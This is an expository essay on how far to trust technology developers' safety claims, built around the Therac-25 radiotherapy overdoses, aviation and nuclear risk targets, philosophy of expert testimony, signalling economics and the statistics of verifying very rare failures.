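# Trusting technology developers on the safety of their own products

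## What a developer claims when it says a product is safe

Most people cannot check for themselves whether the technology they use is safe, so they rely on someone else's word. The best-informed people usually work for the developer, the organisation that designed or made the product, and the developer gains if others judge the product safe. The question of how much to trust the developer's word arises for aircraft, medicines, nuclear reactors and software, including AI. Philosophers, statisticians, psychologists and regulators have each worked on parts of it.

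In early 1986, a hospital in Yakima, Washington, wrote to Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a state-owned company, about a possible injury from its Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine. A patient had developed a striped reddening on her hip during treatment. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs the case from lawsuits and government files. Before writing to AECL, the staff had ruled out a reaction to chemotherapy. They had also X-rayed the patient's heating pad and found that its wires did not match the stripes. AECL's technical support supervisor replied that neither a malfunction nor an operator's mistake could have caused the damage, gave two pages of technical reasons, and added that there had apparently been no similar injuries elsewhere. The staff recorded the injury as "cause unknown". A year later the machine overdosed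 a second patient at Yakima, and the staff concluded that it had overdosed the first one too. Leveson and Turner count six massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987, across the eleven machines in use.

The hospital's physicist later explained why the staff had believed the company. AECL had modified the machine a few months before and told its customers that the change improved the hazard rate "by at least five orders of magnitude", a factor of 100,000. After that, a malfunction did not seem a realistic possibility. The staff could not inspect the software, whose design AECL treated as proprietary, and nobody had told them about the other patients. An operator involved in one of the other overdoses testified that her training had led her to think an overdose was virtually impossible because the machine had so many safety mechanisms.

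The Yakima staff showed deference, which means believing something because an expert says it, either by adopting the expert's view outright or by giving it more weight than one's own. It is hard to call them foolish, given what they knew.

### Four judgements in one sentence

When a developer says its product is safe, it is making claims about four things: how the product works, how it can fail and how often, whether that failure rate meets the safety target (the stated level of risk or protection the product must achieve), and whether the target is strict enough. The developer can be right about one of these and badly wrong about another.

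The developer's advantage is greatest in knowing how the product works. AECL's engineers had invented the folded accelerator used in the Therac-25. They knew that its X-ray mode needed a beam current about 100 times greater than its electron mode, and that a turntable in the wrong position could therefore expose a patient to an enormous dose. Nobody at Yakima knew the machine in that way. But sometimes only a few people in an organisation hold its knowledge. One programmer wrote the Therac-25's software over several years, apparently with very little documentation, and left in 1986. AECL's quality assurance manager seems not to have known that the machine reused routines from an earlier model, the Therac-20.

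Knowing how a product works helps analysts judge how it can fail, but they can only count the failures they have thought of. In 1983 AECL drew up a fault tree, a diagram that traces an accident back to its possible causes. The analysts gave the event "computer selects wrong mode" a probability of four in a billion without justifying the figure. They also assumed that testing had reduced programming errors, and they left any remaining software errors out of the analysis. The resulting estimate therefore covered only faulty components and random computer errors, although most of the danger lay in the program.

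The people who exposed that danger worked at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas. After an overdose there in March 1986, AECL's engineers ran the machine through a day of tests and could not reproduce the fault. After another in April, the centre's physicist sat down with the operator and had her repeat exactly what she had done. They found that the fault appeared when someone edited the prescription quickly, as a practised typist does. AECL could not reproduce it either until the physicist explained about the speed. Its engineers then measured a dose of 25,000 rads, where a typical single treatment is about 200. On this question the users held evidence that the developer lacked. (There is also a statistical limit on what any amount of affordable testing can prove about very rare failures, and it binds the most scrupulous developer.)

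Checking a failure rate against a target mostly means comparing two numbers, which anyone who has them can do as well as the developer. The result is only as reliable as the failure rate used.

Whether the target is strict enough is a different sort of question, because the answer depends on how much risk people ought to accept, and for what. An engineer's training does not settle that. The word "impossible" is attractive in a letter to a customer partly because, unlike "very unlikely", it removes the question. A failure that cannot happen has a rate of zero, which meets every target, so nobody needs to ask how strict the target should have been.

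### Two targets in numbers

For airliners in the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sets the target in *System Design and Analysis* (2024), its guidance to manufacturers. The FAA grades failures by their consequences. A catastrophic failure condition is one that would kill multiple people, normally with the loss of the aircraft, and it must be "extremely improbable". This means that nobody expects it to occur during the total operational life of all airplanes of the type, and that its average probability per flight hour is on the order of 10⁻⁹ (one in a billion) or less. For less severe failures, the limit is 10⁻⁷ for a hazardous condition and 10⁻⁵ for a major one.

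Suppose that 1,000 aircraft of one type each fly 3,000 hours a year for thirty years, for a total of 90 million flight hours. A catastrophic failure condition at the limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour then has about a 9% chance of occurring at least once in the life of the fleet, which is a fair reading of "not anticipated". But the limit applies to each catastrophic condition separately. If the design had a hundred such conditions, all at the limit, the expected number of catastrophes over those thirty years would be about nine.

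FAA's figures are not accident-rate goals, and meeting them provides only "some, but not necessarily sufficient, evidence" that a design complies with the rule. No single failure may lead to catastrophe, and FAA will not accept a single failure as extremely improbable except in narrow circumstances. The calculation is also not enough if relevant experience indicates that the failure can occur. Under a rule of this kind, the unexplained burn on a patient in Yakima would have counted as relevant experience and outweighed AECL's figure of four in a billion.

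Staff of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) recommended in *Modifications to the Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement* (2000) that the agency keep its goal for core damage, meaning an accident that severely damages the fuel inside a reactor. The goal was a core damage frequency of 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year, or one accident for every 10,000 years that a single reactor operates. It was subsidiary to two broader health goals. The first was that, for an average person living near a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk from all the other accidents to which Americans are generally exposed. The second set the same proportion for cancer deaths. The staff described all three as goals to strive for, and a plant that missed them would not automatically be in breach.

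A country with 100 reactors, each exactly at the core damage figure of 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year, would accumulate 4,000 reactor-years in four decades. If accidents at different plants are independent, the chance of at least one in that time is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁴)⁴⁰⁰⁰, or about 33%. Reactor physics can't be used to determine whether that risk is acceptable, because the answer depends on how bad core damage would be for people outside the plants, what the electricity is worth to them, and what would replace it.

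The figure of 10⁻⁴ is a choice that experts made. When the NRC adopted its safety goals in 1986, it wrote only that it sought "reasonable assurance" that a severe core damage accident would not occur at an American plant. According to NRC (1997), one commissioner suggested 10⁻⁴ in separate remarks attached to that policy, and the agency's advisory committee proposed the same figure in a letter the following year. In 1990 the commissioners called it a useful benchmark.

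A failure rate is almost meaningless without a description of the harm involved. The reactor target of one core-damage event in 10,000 reactor-years works out at about 10⁻⁸ per hour of operation, some ten times looser than the airliner figure. Comparing the two means little, because the loss of an airliner usually kills people, while core damage can occur without killing anyone.

### Targets in words

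Many safety targets contain no number. American law requires nuclear plants to provide "adequate protection", and the NRC staff acknowledged that the Atomic Energy Act does not explicitly define the phrase. They accepted this on the grounds that a judgement of adequacy takes in the quality of design, construction, maintenance and operation, which an estimate of risk does not fully capture. That seems right but incomplete, because with a standard set in words, a regulator can also respond to a danger that nobody foresaw when the rules were written.

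A developer that calls its own product's risk "acceptable" sets a standard and claims to meet it at the same time, so a reader cannot tell which part to dispute. With a numerical target, an outsider can at least ask for the developer's risk estimate and compare it with the limit. AI companies often use terms like "acceptable". *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) treats "safe enough" as interchangeable with posing no "unacceptable risk", but the worked example it sketches has to set a numerical limit, a yearly probability below 10⁻⁷ of an event that kills 1,000 people or more.

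### Who decides what is safe enough

Stating a number makes the safety standard visible but does not show that the standard is right. *The Epistemology of Technological Risk*, an essay on how people judge technological dangers, gives one reason. Suppose I can earn a fortune by creating some danger, and the expected harm is the same whether the danger falls on me or on you. The two risks are arguably equal in size, but it does not follow that they are equally acceptable. It also matters who bears the risk and who gets the benefit, and a failure rate records neither. A developer very often profits while somebody else faces the danger.

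At a public workshop that the NRC held in 1999, a representative of Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, feared that revised safety goals would become a means of relaxing the rules. Industry representatives feared that making figures such as core damage frequency fundamental goals would create a much stricter standard. The dispute was partly factual, since the Public Citizen representative also doubted the industry's risk estimates. But better estimates would not have ended it, because the two sides wanted different amounts of protection.

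Engineers can reasonably reply that they know what a stricter target would cost and whether anyone could build to it, and that a standard written without that knowledge can do harm. Untreated tumours kill people, for example, which is why hospitals bought radiotherapy machines. The FAA, also arguing from experience, has kept the probability figures worked out for Concorde because the safety that airliners achieve in service "continues to be acceptable". The decision should take all of this into account, but none of it gives the developer a larger say than anyone else in how to weigh a passenger's life against the price of a ticket. Somebody still has to judge on the public's behalf whether that level of safety is "acceptable".

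### The best-informed party and the party with most to gain

An interested expert is an expert who gains or loses depending on what others believe about the question. Such a person has a conflict of interest, meaning that the stake could pull their judgement away from what the evidence supports, whether or not it does. Saying that AECL had a conflict of interest therefore describes its position and does not accuse anyone of lying.

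The first reason to defer to the developer is that it has more information, including the design documents, the test results and the engineers who remember why a part has the shape it has. Outsiders who distrust it may replace a good estimate with a poor one. The developer also has reasons to avoid accidents. The Therac-25 injuries, for example, led to lawsuits against AECL and, in 1987, a recall for extensive redesign. Outsiders, too, can have a stake in the outcome, as rivals, campaigners and litigants do.

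A developer's safety claims call for caution because a finding that the product is safe helps sell it, while much of the harm from a mistake falls on other people. The developer also decides which facts to disclose. When the physicist at Tyler asked AECL in March 1986 whether it knew of any other overexposures, its staff said no, by his account. Yet the company had investigated a radiation injury in Hamilton, Ontario, the previous summer. Leveson and Turner find the answer odd. They also report that US investigators saw no proper mechanism at AECL for following up suspected accidents, so ignorance inside the company may partly explain it. The physicist could not tell whether the staff were ignorant or concealing what they knew, and his patients were at risk either way. The centre put the machine back into service on 7 April. Four days later it gave another man an overdose, and he died within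 three weeks.

Neither starting point settles how far to defer to a developer, but several kinds of evidence could help. The theory of testimony can show how much a statement should move a listener who knows the speaker's stake, and the statistics of rare failures can show how wrong even an unbiased developer may be. Experiments can isolate how a stake affects judgement. Forecasting records, and comparisons of experts with and without a stake, can show whether similar effects occur outside the laboratory. Operating records make it possible to compare claimed failure rates with the accidents that followed. AI developers' assessments of their own systems show what the problem looks like when the operating record is still short, and trials of outside checking can show whether a different judge does better.

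## How much weight an interested expert's word deserves

A statement supports a claim only to the extent that the speaker would have been less likely to make it if the claim were false. The likelihood ratio measures this support by dividing the probability of hearing the statement if the claim is true by the probability of hearing it if the claim is false. If an expert would call any product safe, the ratio is 1, and a listener learns nothing from the expert's word, however well the expert understands the product.

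In an invented example, a listener initially believes a product has a 0.7 chance of being safe. A disinterested expert says "safe" with probability 0.95 if the product is safe and 0.2 if it is not. The developer says "safe" with probability 0.99 if it is safe and 0.8 if it is not. The wrong answers need not be lies, since engineers can miss a fault they would rather not find. To update, the listener multiplies the starting odds of 7 to 3 by the likelihood ratio of what the speaker said.

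| Statement | Probability if safe | Probability if unsafe | Likelihood ratio | Chance of "safe" afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinterested expert: "safe" | 0.95 | 0.20 | 4.75 | 0.92 |
| Developer: "safe" | 0.99 | 0.80 | 1.24 | 0.74 |
| Disinterested expert: "unsafe" | 0.05 | 0.80 | 1/16 | 0.13 |
| Developer: "unsafe" | 0.01 | 0.20 | 1/20 | 0.10 |

The developer's engineers may well know the product better than the outside expert. But their reassurance raises the listener's probability that the product is safe only from 0.70 to 0.74, because they would probably have given it even if the product were unsafe.

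A developer that calls its own product unsafe is making a statement against interest, meaning one that goes against the speaker's own interests. In this example, that statement deserves slightly more weight than the disinterested expert's warning, because the developer hardly ever calls a safe product unsafe. But the developer says "unsafe" only about 7% of the time, although the product is unsafe 30% of the time, so a listener who waits for an admission will get no warning about four out of five dangerous products.

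The admission is also only as strong as its cost. A developer might exaggerate a danger to make its product sound powerful, to invite rules that would burden its rivals, or to protect itself in court. If it calls a safe product unsafe 5% of the time instead of 1%, the likelihood ratio weakens from 1/20 to 1/4, and the listener ends at 0.37 instead of 0.10. (AI companies' public admissions of risk raise this difficulty.)

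### Judging the speaker

The example supplied the probabilities, but a real listener has to estimate them. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how a novice, someone who would not rely on his own opinions in a field, could be justified in trusting one expert over a rival. He listed five sources of evidence: the arguments each expert gives, the agreement of other experts, appraisals of the experts' competence (including their credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records.

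An expert's arguments give a novice limited help in deciding whom to trust, because most premises in a technical argument are what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that a novice cannot check whether they are true. Goldman suggests that if one expert rebuts every point her rival makes, and the rival never rebuts hers, a novice can take that as a sign of greater expertise without following the details. He concedes that speed and polish are poor signs, because a well-coached witness has both. In a later essay, *Experts*, Grundmann doubts that performance in debate deserves any substantial weight, since a quack may do as well as a competent expert.

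There is often no rival expert to dispute a developer's claims. The hospital staff at Yakima could not have tested the technical reasons in AECL's letter about the Therac-25, but they could have checked its statement that there had been no similar injuries elsewhere by calling other hospitals, if they had known which ones to call.

Credentials mostly show that a person has mastered a field's methods to the satisfaction of others in it. They are much better evidence that AECL's engineers understood accelerators than that the engineers had judged this machine fairly, because even a genuine expert's view on a particular question may come from a vested interest rather than from expertise, as Grundmann points out.

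Goldman holds that if a novice has excellent evidence that one expert is biased, no such evidence about the other, and nothing else to go on, he should trust the unbiased one more. He adds that a stake can distort sincere opinions as well as prompt lies, and cites a comparison of drug studies by who had paid for them. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, objects that in lasting disputes each side accuses the other of having a stake. Climate sceptics, for instance, point out that climate scientists depend on grants. A novice can see that both sides have something to gain but cannot easily tell whose judgement is more distorted. A developer's stake is obvious, but it is still hard to see how much it affects the developer's judgement, and the result in the example depended on the 0.8.

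Money is only part of an expert's stake. Guerrero (2021), in *The Interested Expert Problem and the Epistemology of Juries*, separates narrow interests, such as the wealth and health of oneself and one's family, from broad ones, which concern what a person thinks would be better for others. He imagines a biochemist who works on safety at a company that makes genetically modified organisms, comes to believe that they are vital to reducing hunger, and starts to campaign for rules that permit them. Even without her salary, she would not be disinterested. But her belief may be correct, and she may have learned this through her work. Guerrero's lung specialist, who campaigns against cigarettes after years of treating cancer patients, formed his convictions in much the same way, and few people would trust him less on lung cancer because of it.

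Guerrero thinks the problem is worst when everyone with the relevant expertise has aligned interests. This can easily happen with a new product, because the only people who have seen inside it may be those who built it.

### Track records

Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence, because a claim that only experts can judge at first may later become one that anyone can check. In 2001 only an astronomer could say whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but people there on the day will be able to see for themselves. Similarly, a customer who doesn't know how to fix an air conditioner can tell whether it runs after a repair.

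A safety claim is harder to check than a repair. Levy gives the example of a mechanic who replaces your brake pads. If the new pads work, you know that he can fit brake pads, but not whether the old ones needed replacing. Likewise, passengers who land safely learn that their aircraft did not fail that day, but very little about how close it came to failing.

When a developer nearly always says "safe", it is also hard to tell from its record whether it examines its products. The developer in the invented example does examine them, and it is right 74% of the time when it says "safe", but a developer who called every product safe would be right 70% of the time. A listener would need several hundred past verdicts to tell the two apart, and few companies have launched that many products.

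Even a complete track record can mislead while it is short. In *Track Records*, Huang simulated a community of scientists estimating how often a coin lands heads. Each scientist tosses the coin once a round and predicts the next toss, and everyone can see how accurate everyone else's predictions have been. In one version the scientists learn only from their own tosses, and in the other they also move towards the opinions of colleagues with the best records. Over 600 runs of 100 rounds, the second group was less accurate on average, and its most trusted scientists were less reliably the accurate ones.

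Early luck misled the scientists in the simulation. Some predicted the first few tosses well by chance, and their colleagues adopted their errors. Opinions then became so similar that later predictions hardly distinguished the good judges from the bad. Accuracy improved greatly when the scientists waited for 50 tosses before listening to each other. The result does not transfer directly to a company and its customers, because the simulated scientists have no stake in the answer and all do their own research. But it does suggest caution about a developer whose first two or three products happened to go well.

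### When agreement adds nothing

Developers often answer doubts by pointing to the number of qualified people who share their view. Goldman worked out when such numbers should count. Let H be the claim that a product is safe, and let X and Y stand for two experts' beliefs that it is. If a listener knows only what the first expert believes, the likelihood ratio is

P(X | H) / P(X | not H).

If the listener learns that both experts believe H, the ratio becomes

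[P(X | H) / P(X | not H)] × [P(Y | X and H) / P(Y | X and not H)].

The second expert contributes only the right-hand bracket. If she blindly follows the first expert, she is certain to agree with him whether or not the product is safe, so both probabilities in the bracket are 1 and her agreement changes nothing. Goldman shows that this can also happen when she doesn't follow him blindly. She might agree with him only 80% of the time, or 40%, but the bracket still equals 1 if she is just as likely to agree when he is wrong as when he is right. Goldman calls her a "non-discriminating reflector" of the first expert.

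A second expert's agreement adds weight only if she would have been less likely to agree if the first expert were wrong. She might have reached her view independently, for example by running her own experiment. Or she might have started from his reasons, looked for flaws he had not considered, and found that the reasons held up.

Now suppose ten of a developer's employees each declare the product safe, and each statement has the same likelihood ratio as the developer's did above, 1.24. If their judgments are independent given the product's actual safety, the listener's probability that it is safe should rise from 0.70 to 0.95. If nine of them are repeating the tenth, it should rise only to 0.74. The listener therefore needs to know how each employee came to make the statement.

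For some questions, most people in a company can only repeat what a colleague told them. A hundred AECL employees vouching for the Therac-25's software would have added almost nothing to the word of the one programmer who wrote it. A public endorsement can also be weak evidence even when the engineer giving it has tested the product herself and formed a sound opinion. If the company publishes only favourable opinions and can always find one, an endorsement is equally likely to appear whether or not the product is safe.

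Employees can still be valuable witnesses. A test team that has its own data and is free to publish bad results satisfies Goldman's condition, even though the developer pays its wages. An employee who publicly disagrees with the company is usually making a statement against interest, which has the same strength and weakness as any other such statement.

Goldman's condition applies to critics too. Ten campaigners who have all read the same report are worth roughly one report.

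### Adopting an expert's view or weighing it

So far the listener has treated an expert's word as one more piece of evidence. Some philosophers think this is a mistake when the expert knows better. Linda Zagzebski holds that an authority's word gives a "preemptive" reason for belief, which replaces the listener's own reasons on the question. The listener still knows those reasons but does not weigh them against what the authority said, much as a driver at a red light does not weigh the law against being in a hurry. Lackey sets out this view and argues against it in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*.

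The main argument for this view comes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. Suppose I make more mistakes than an authority does over some range of questions, and I decide to make up my own mind first and then give the authority's opinion some extra weight. The extra weight will sometimes change my verdict, but I will still overrule the authority in other cases. My error rate matches the authority's where I end up agreeing with it, but I keep my own, higher rate where I overrule it, so I have to stop overruling the authority to do as well as it does.

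Zagzebski also describes an experiment in which a light flashes green 75% of the time and red otherwise, and the subject has to predict each flash. Rats always choose green and are right 75% of the time. People tend to choose green on 75% of trials, which makes them right only 62.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25).

Lackey replies that the argument does not require listeners to set their own reasons aside. A listener who treats the expert's word as evidence strong enough to outweigh everything else would score exactly as well. Some policies would score better, such as following the expert except when what she says is highly doubtful. But to notice that a statement is doubtful, the listener has to compare it with everything else he knows.

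Zagzebski considers a doctor who tells you to take 4,000 pills an hour for the rest of your life. She says the doctor stops being an authority for you, because you trust your belief that this is too many pills more than you trust your belief that the doctor is an authority. To Lackey, this looks like weighing evidence under another name. She also thinks that someone who relies wholly on an authority will stop collecting their own evidence, and will have nothing to fall back on if the authority turns out to be unreliable.

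Grundmann defends full deference on different grounds. He argues that once a layperson recognises that an expert has considered more of the evidence and reasons better from it, the layperson's own reasons lose their force, because acting on them could only lead away from the better answer. That seems right for a mathematician judging a proof, but it is less convincing when the layperson has evidence the expert has never seen. For example, the operator at Tyler knew how fast she typed, but AECL's engineers did not.

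The two camps' views on interested experts are fairly close. Grundmann tells laypeople not to follow an expert they find has vested interests, even if the expertise is real. This rule would stop a hospital from adopting its supplier's view outright, but taken strictly it goes too far, because the hospital would have to ignore the developer altogether. If the hospital weighs the developer's word instead, it can still use what the developer knows about how the machine works, as well as the developer's admissions of danger, which in the invented example were the most informative statements anyone made.

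Listeners also have stakes, which can distort how much weight they give an expert's word. A clinic with a waiting list wants the machine to be safe, and it may find reasons to give the developer's reassuring letter more weight than it deserves.

### Whether laypeople can do the weighing

Anderson (2011) argues in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* that ordinary citizens can judge scientific experts well enough without judging the science. She proposes four criteria. The first is expertise, which rises from laypeople through science graduates and people with doctorates in the field to its active researchers and leaders. The second is honesty, which conflicts of interest, faked data or misleading statements call into question. The third is what she calls epistemic responsibility, meaning whether experts submit to peer review, share their data, and answer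 objections instead of repeating themselves. The fourth is consensus among the experts who meet the first three criteria. Using global warming as her example, Anderson argues that anyone with an ordinary education and access to the web can apply the criteria easily.

Climate science has public surveys of what researchers believe and thousands of published papers. A new product may have neither, and much of the evidence about its safety may be confidential. Anderson also advises laypeople to suspend judgement until there is a consensus. A citizen can do that about a theory, but a hospital with patients booked for Monday has to decide whether to use a new machine.

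Levy objects more generally that novices cannot apply Anderson's and Goldman's criteria independently of whom they already trust, though he accepts that the criteria pick out reliable experts and that people use them. To tell whether a consensus is suspicious, for example, you need to know enough about the field to judge how much its scientists ought to rely on one another. Credentials have the same weakness, because each side recognises the institutions it trusts. He thinks novices who try to settle such disputes are as unreliable as experts who pronounce on fields outside their own.

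Levy's argument is strongest for disputes like the one over climate change, in which well-funded parties work hard to look like real experts. Some of Anderson's checks remain useful despite this argument. A layperson can see that a company has refused to release its test results, or that it has answered a question about injuries by describing its commitment to quality. These checks are better at lowering trust than at raising it. Grundmann similarly argues that signs of dishonesty or bias are reasons not to follow an expert, but that their absence does not show that someone is an expert, since an honest person may know nothing about the subject.

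Moti Mizrahi doubts that expert opinion deserves much weight. In 2013 he argued that an expert's judgement is evidence only if expert judgements are reliable, and that under uncertainty they are often no better than novices' judgements or chance. He observed that nobody would trust a watch that was right 55% of the time. His *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias* adds studies in which experts show much the same biases as everyone else. Expert police drivers overrated themselves, just as novices did. Anchoring (the pull of an initial number on later estimates) and hindsight influenced judges. Both expert and novice programmers tended to test software with data that fitted what they already believed about it, which is a concern for anyone who relies on a developer's testing.

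But two people can share a bias without being equally accurate. A medical physicist and a passer-by may both be prone to anchoring, but only the physicist can say what 25,000 rads will do to a patient. Goldman's examples also support this. The engineers who first landed a spacecraft on the moon had to find a sequence of steps that worked among indefinitely many that did not, and they did not find it by guessing. Even the 55% watch has a little value, at least on a yes-or-no question. A source that is right 55% of the time, whichever answer is true, has a likelihood ratio of 0.55/0.45, or about 1.22, which is nearly the same as that of the developer's reassurance in the invented example.

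Mizrahi limits his argument to cases in which nobody knows the answer and the expert's opinion is the only reason to believe it. The argument therefore mostly does not apply to developers' knowledge of how a product works, because drawings, measurements and demonstrations can support that. A developer's estimate of how often the product will fail in some way that nobody has yet seen is much closer to the cases he means.

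### What talk and silence can convey

Philosophers usually treat a speaker's reliability as something for the listener to find out, while economists have tried to derive it from what the speaker wants. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel studied what later economists call cheap talk, in which a speaker who knows some fact can say anything without penalty and a listener then acts. In the simplest version of their model, adapted here to a product, safety is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The listener wants their trust in the product to equal its safety, and the developer wants that trust to be higher by a fixed amount b.

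The developer cannot credibly announce its product's exact safety level, because the listener knows that the developer would gain by overstating the number if it were believed. Vague statements can still be credible. Suppose safety runs from 0 to 1 and the developer wants the listener's response to exceed the true level by b = 0.1. The most the developer can convey is whether safety is below or above 0.3. The listener responds with the midpoint of the range, 0.15 for "below" and 0.65 for "above". A developer whose product is exactly at 0.3 wants a response of 0.4, which is equally far from both, so it has no reason to prefer either message. A developer with a less safe product does better by saying "below", and one with a safer product does better by saying "above".

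The amount that talk can convey shrinks as interests diverge. If b is 0.01, the developer can credibly distinguish seven ranges. At 0.25 or more it can distinguish none, and the listener might as well not ask. (These are upper limits. In every such model there is also an outcome in which the listener ignores the speaker and the speaker therefore has no reason to be informative.)

The listener in this model loses detail but is not misled on average, because he knows how large b is and allows for it. Real customers seldom know b. If they underestimate the developer's stake, they will trust the product too much, and if they overestimate it, they will ignore useful information.

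Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, in separate papers published in 1981, studied a speaker who may stay silent but cannot lie, because the listener can verify any claim. If products' safety scores were spread evenly from 0 to 100 and every developer kept quiet, buyers would assume a score of 50, the average. Developers whose products scored above 50 would therefore gain by publishing. The silent ones would then average 25, so those above 25 would publish too, and so on down the scale. In the end only the worst product would have no published score, so buyers are right to treat silence as bad news.

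Asking for test results and assuming the worst when they don't arrive works only if the buyer knows that the developer has them. Suppose that half of all developers have never run the test, and that nobody can prove they haven't. Buyers then treat silence less harshly because it may be innocent, and developers with bad results can hide among those with none. In this invented case, the process stops at a score of about 41. Developers that know their score is lower stay silent, and buyers treat their products as if they had scored 41, even if the true score is 5. The physicist at Tyler was in much the same position as these buyers when he asked AECL about other overexposures.

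The reasoning also assumes that the listener can check what the developer claims. AECL's customers could not inspect its software. A claim about a very rare failure may stay uncheckable even after years of use, because a long run without accidents is consistent with both a rate of one failure per billion hours and a rate a hundred times higher.

Sellers of ordinary goods can get around this by offering a warranty, a solution Grossman examined in the same paper. A promise to pay for breakdowns costs the maker of a bad washing machine more than the maker of a good one, so buyers can learn something from the offer. A promise to pay for a catastrophe is much less informative. The company probably won't have to pay while its present managers are in charge, and if it does, the damages may exceed everything it owns. The promise therefore costs a careless developer little more than a careful one.

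## How an honest developer can misjudge a rare failure

A developer that has nothing to gain from a reassuring answer and reports exactly what it believes can still misjudge the rate of a rare failure by a factor of a thousand or more. Its engineers may never have had the chance to learn how often such failures happen, and their argument for a low rate may contain a mistake. When several honest developers judge the same danger, the one whose estimate is too low is the most likely to go ahead.

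### Skill needs feedback

Daniel Kahneman studied how intuitive judgement goes wrong, while Gary Klein studied people whose intuition works, such as fire commanders. They set out to map their disagreements and found that they mostly agreed. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) gives their two conditions for trusting a professional's intuition. The environment must be regular enough to offer reliable signs of what is coming, and the person must have had the chance to learn those signs through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Some nurses in newborn intensive care units met both conditions and could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood test came back positive, though at first they could not say how. Stock pickers fail the first condition, because if public information predicted a share's price, the price would already reflect it.

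A person can have this kind of skill in one task and lack it in another. Auditors, for example, may judge accounts receivable well and signs of fraud much less well. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and believe it is the norm. A developer's engineers probably have fractionated expertise too. They find out within seconds whether a program crashes and within weeks whether a bracket cracks, so their sense of what will work is valuable.

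Developers get almost no feedback on rare failures. The fleet of 1,000 airliners in the earlier example flies three million hours a year, so an engineer who followed it for forty years would see 120 million flight hours. If a catastrophic failure occurred ten times as often as the FAA's limit of once per billion flight hours, she would still have a 30% chance of never seeing it.

An honest developer might also feel quite sure of her estimate of how likely a failure is. Kahneman and Klein conclude that confidence is an unreliable guide to accuracy because it often depends on how consistent the information is, not how good it is. Larrick and Feiler (2015), in *Expertise in Decision Making*, report that when people are 90% confident of a prediction, they are typically right about 70% of the time. Nobody can run the same check on an engineer who claims to be sure to one part in a billion, because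 it would take billions of her judgements.

In Klein's experience, engineers usually decline to judge matters outside their competence, as weather forecasters do, because their work has standard methods, clear feedback and direct consequences for error. A structural engineer, for example, knows when to call a chemical engineer. This is a safeguard, but it works best when a question clearly belongs to another speciality. An engineer sees the failure rate of a machine she designed as a question in her own field, even when that rate is far outside anything she has observed.

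Klein also devised the "premortem", an exercise that may help. A team imagines that its project has ended in disaster, and each member takes two minutes to write down why. This can bring out doubts that people had kept to themselves and may add a missing branch to a fault tree, but the team cannot use it to work out how often that failure will happen.

### How long a test would have to run

A developer could try to make up for missing experience by testing. Suppose a product fails with the same probability p on every trial, and the trials are independent. The chance that n trials pass without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−np) when p is small. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible after a clean run, set that chance to 5%:

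e^(−np) = 0.05, so np = ln 20 ≈ 3, and p ≈ 3/n.

After 300 trials without a failure, a developer can say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below one in 100. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the true rate were any higher, 300 trials would produce at least one failure more than 95% of the time.

The rule is practical for modest targets. Demonstrating a limit of one failure in 10,000 hours requires 30,000 hours without a failure, which ten machines can run in about four months. A limit of one failure in a billion hours requires three billion. The 1,000 airliners would need a thousand years to fly that long, and a single failure during that time would raise the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours.

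Ricky Butler and George Finelli applied this kind of reasoning to software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). Software can have a failure rate even though it does not wear out and normally does the same thing whenever it gets the same input. Its inputs arrive more or less at random, and a fault stays hidden until an input triggers it. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) mentions a search routine in Java's standard library that programmers had used for nine years before anyone found its bug, which appears only when the routine searches a very large list.

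Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in the same year, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, by asking what an observer should believe after a system has run without failing. If she starts with no idea of the failure rate, a year without failure gives the system only about an even chance of surviving a second year. If she treats every failure rate as equally likely at the start, the chance of surviving another s hours after t hours without failure is t/(t + s). To be confident of one failure in a billion hours after a test of any practical length, she must have been nearly confident of it before the test began.

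The arithmetic also assumes that the test resembles real use. AECL's day of tests at Tyler did not, because nobody typed fast enough to trigger the Therac-25's fault. More days of the same testing would not have revealed it.

### What engineers can know without testing the whole product

Engineers can fairly reply that they can certify an aircraft without flying it for three billion hours. Individual parts fail often enough for engineers to measure their failure rates. If a type of hydraulic pump fails once in 100,000 hours, a hundred pumps on test will produce a failure about every six weeks. If an aircraft has two of these pumps, either of which can do the job alone, and they fail independently, the chance of losing both in the same hour is 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵, or 10⁻¹⁰, which is well inside the airliner limit. Engineers can also calculate the loads on a wing and build it to take more.

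But the two pumps may not fail independently. A bad batch of seals or a maintenance mistake can disable both at once, which engineers call a common-cause failure. If 1% of pump failures disable both pumps, the chance of losing both is about 10⁻⁷ per hour, a thousand times the calculated figure. To stay within 10⁻⁹, no more than one pump failure in 10,000 can do this. By the rule of three, showing that from experience would take 30,000 pump failures, none of which disabled both pumps, or three billion hours of operation at one failure per 100,000 hours.

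Redundancy therefore replaces a claim about the whole system with a claim about independence, which is just as hard to test. Engineers can still support it by reasoning. They can run the pipes along different routes, buy the pumps from different makers and have different mechanics service them. That is often good evidence, but its strength depends on whether someone thought of every way in which the two pumps are connected. (Reactors and the Space Shuttle have since given some estimates of this kind a test.)

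The difficulty is worse with software, because two copies of one program contain the same faults and the second offers no protection against a programming error. A developer can instead have separate teams write different versions, but Butler and Finelli objected that no experiment could confirm that the versions fail independently at such low rates. Programmers working separately can still make mistakes on the same difficult part of a problem. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported on 27 versions of one program, written separately from the same specification, that failed on the same inputs much more often than independence would predict.

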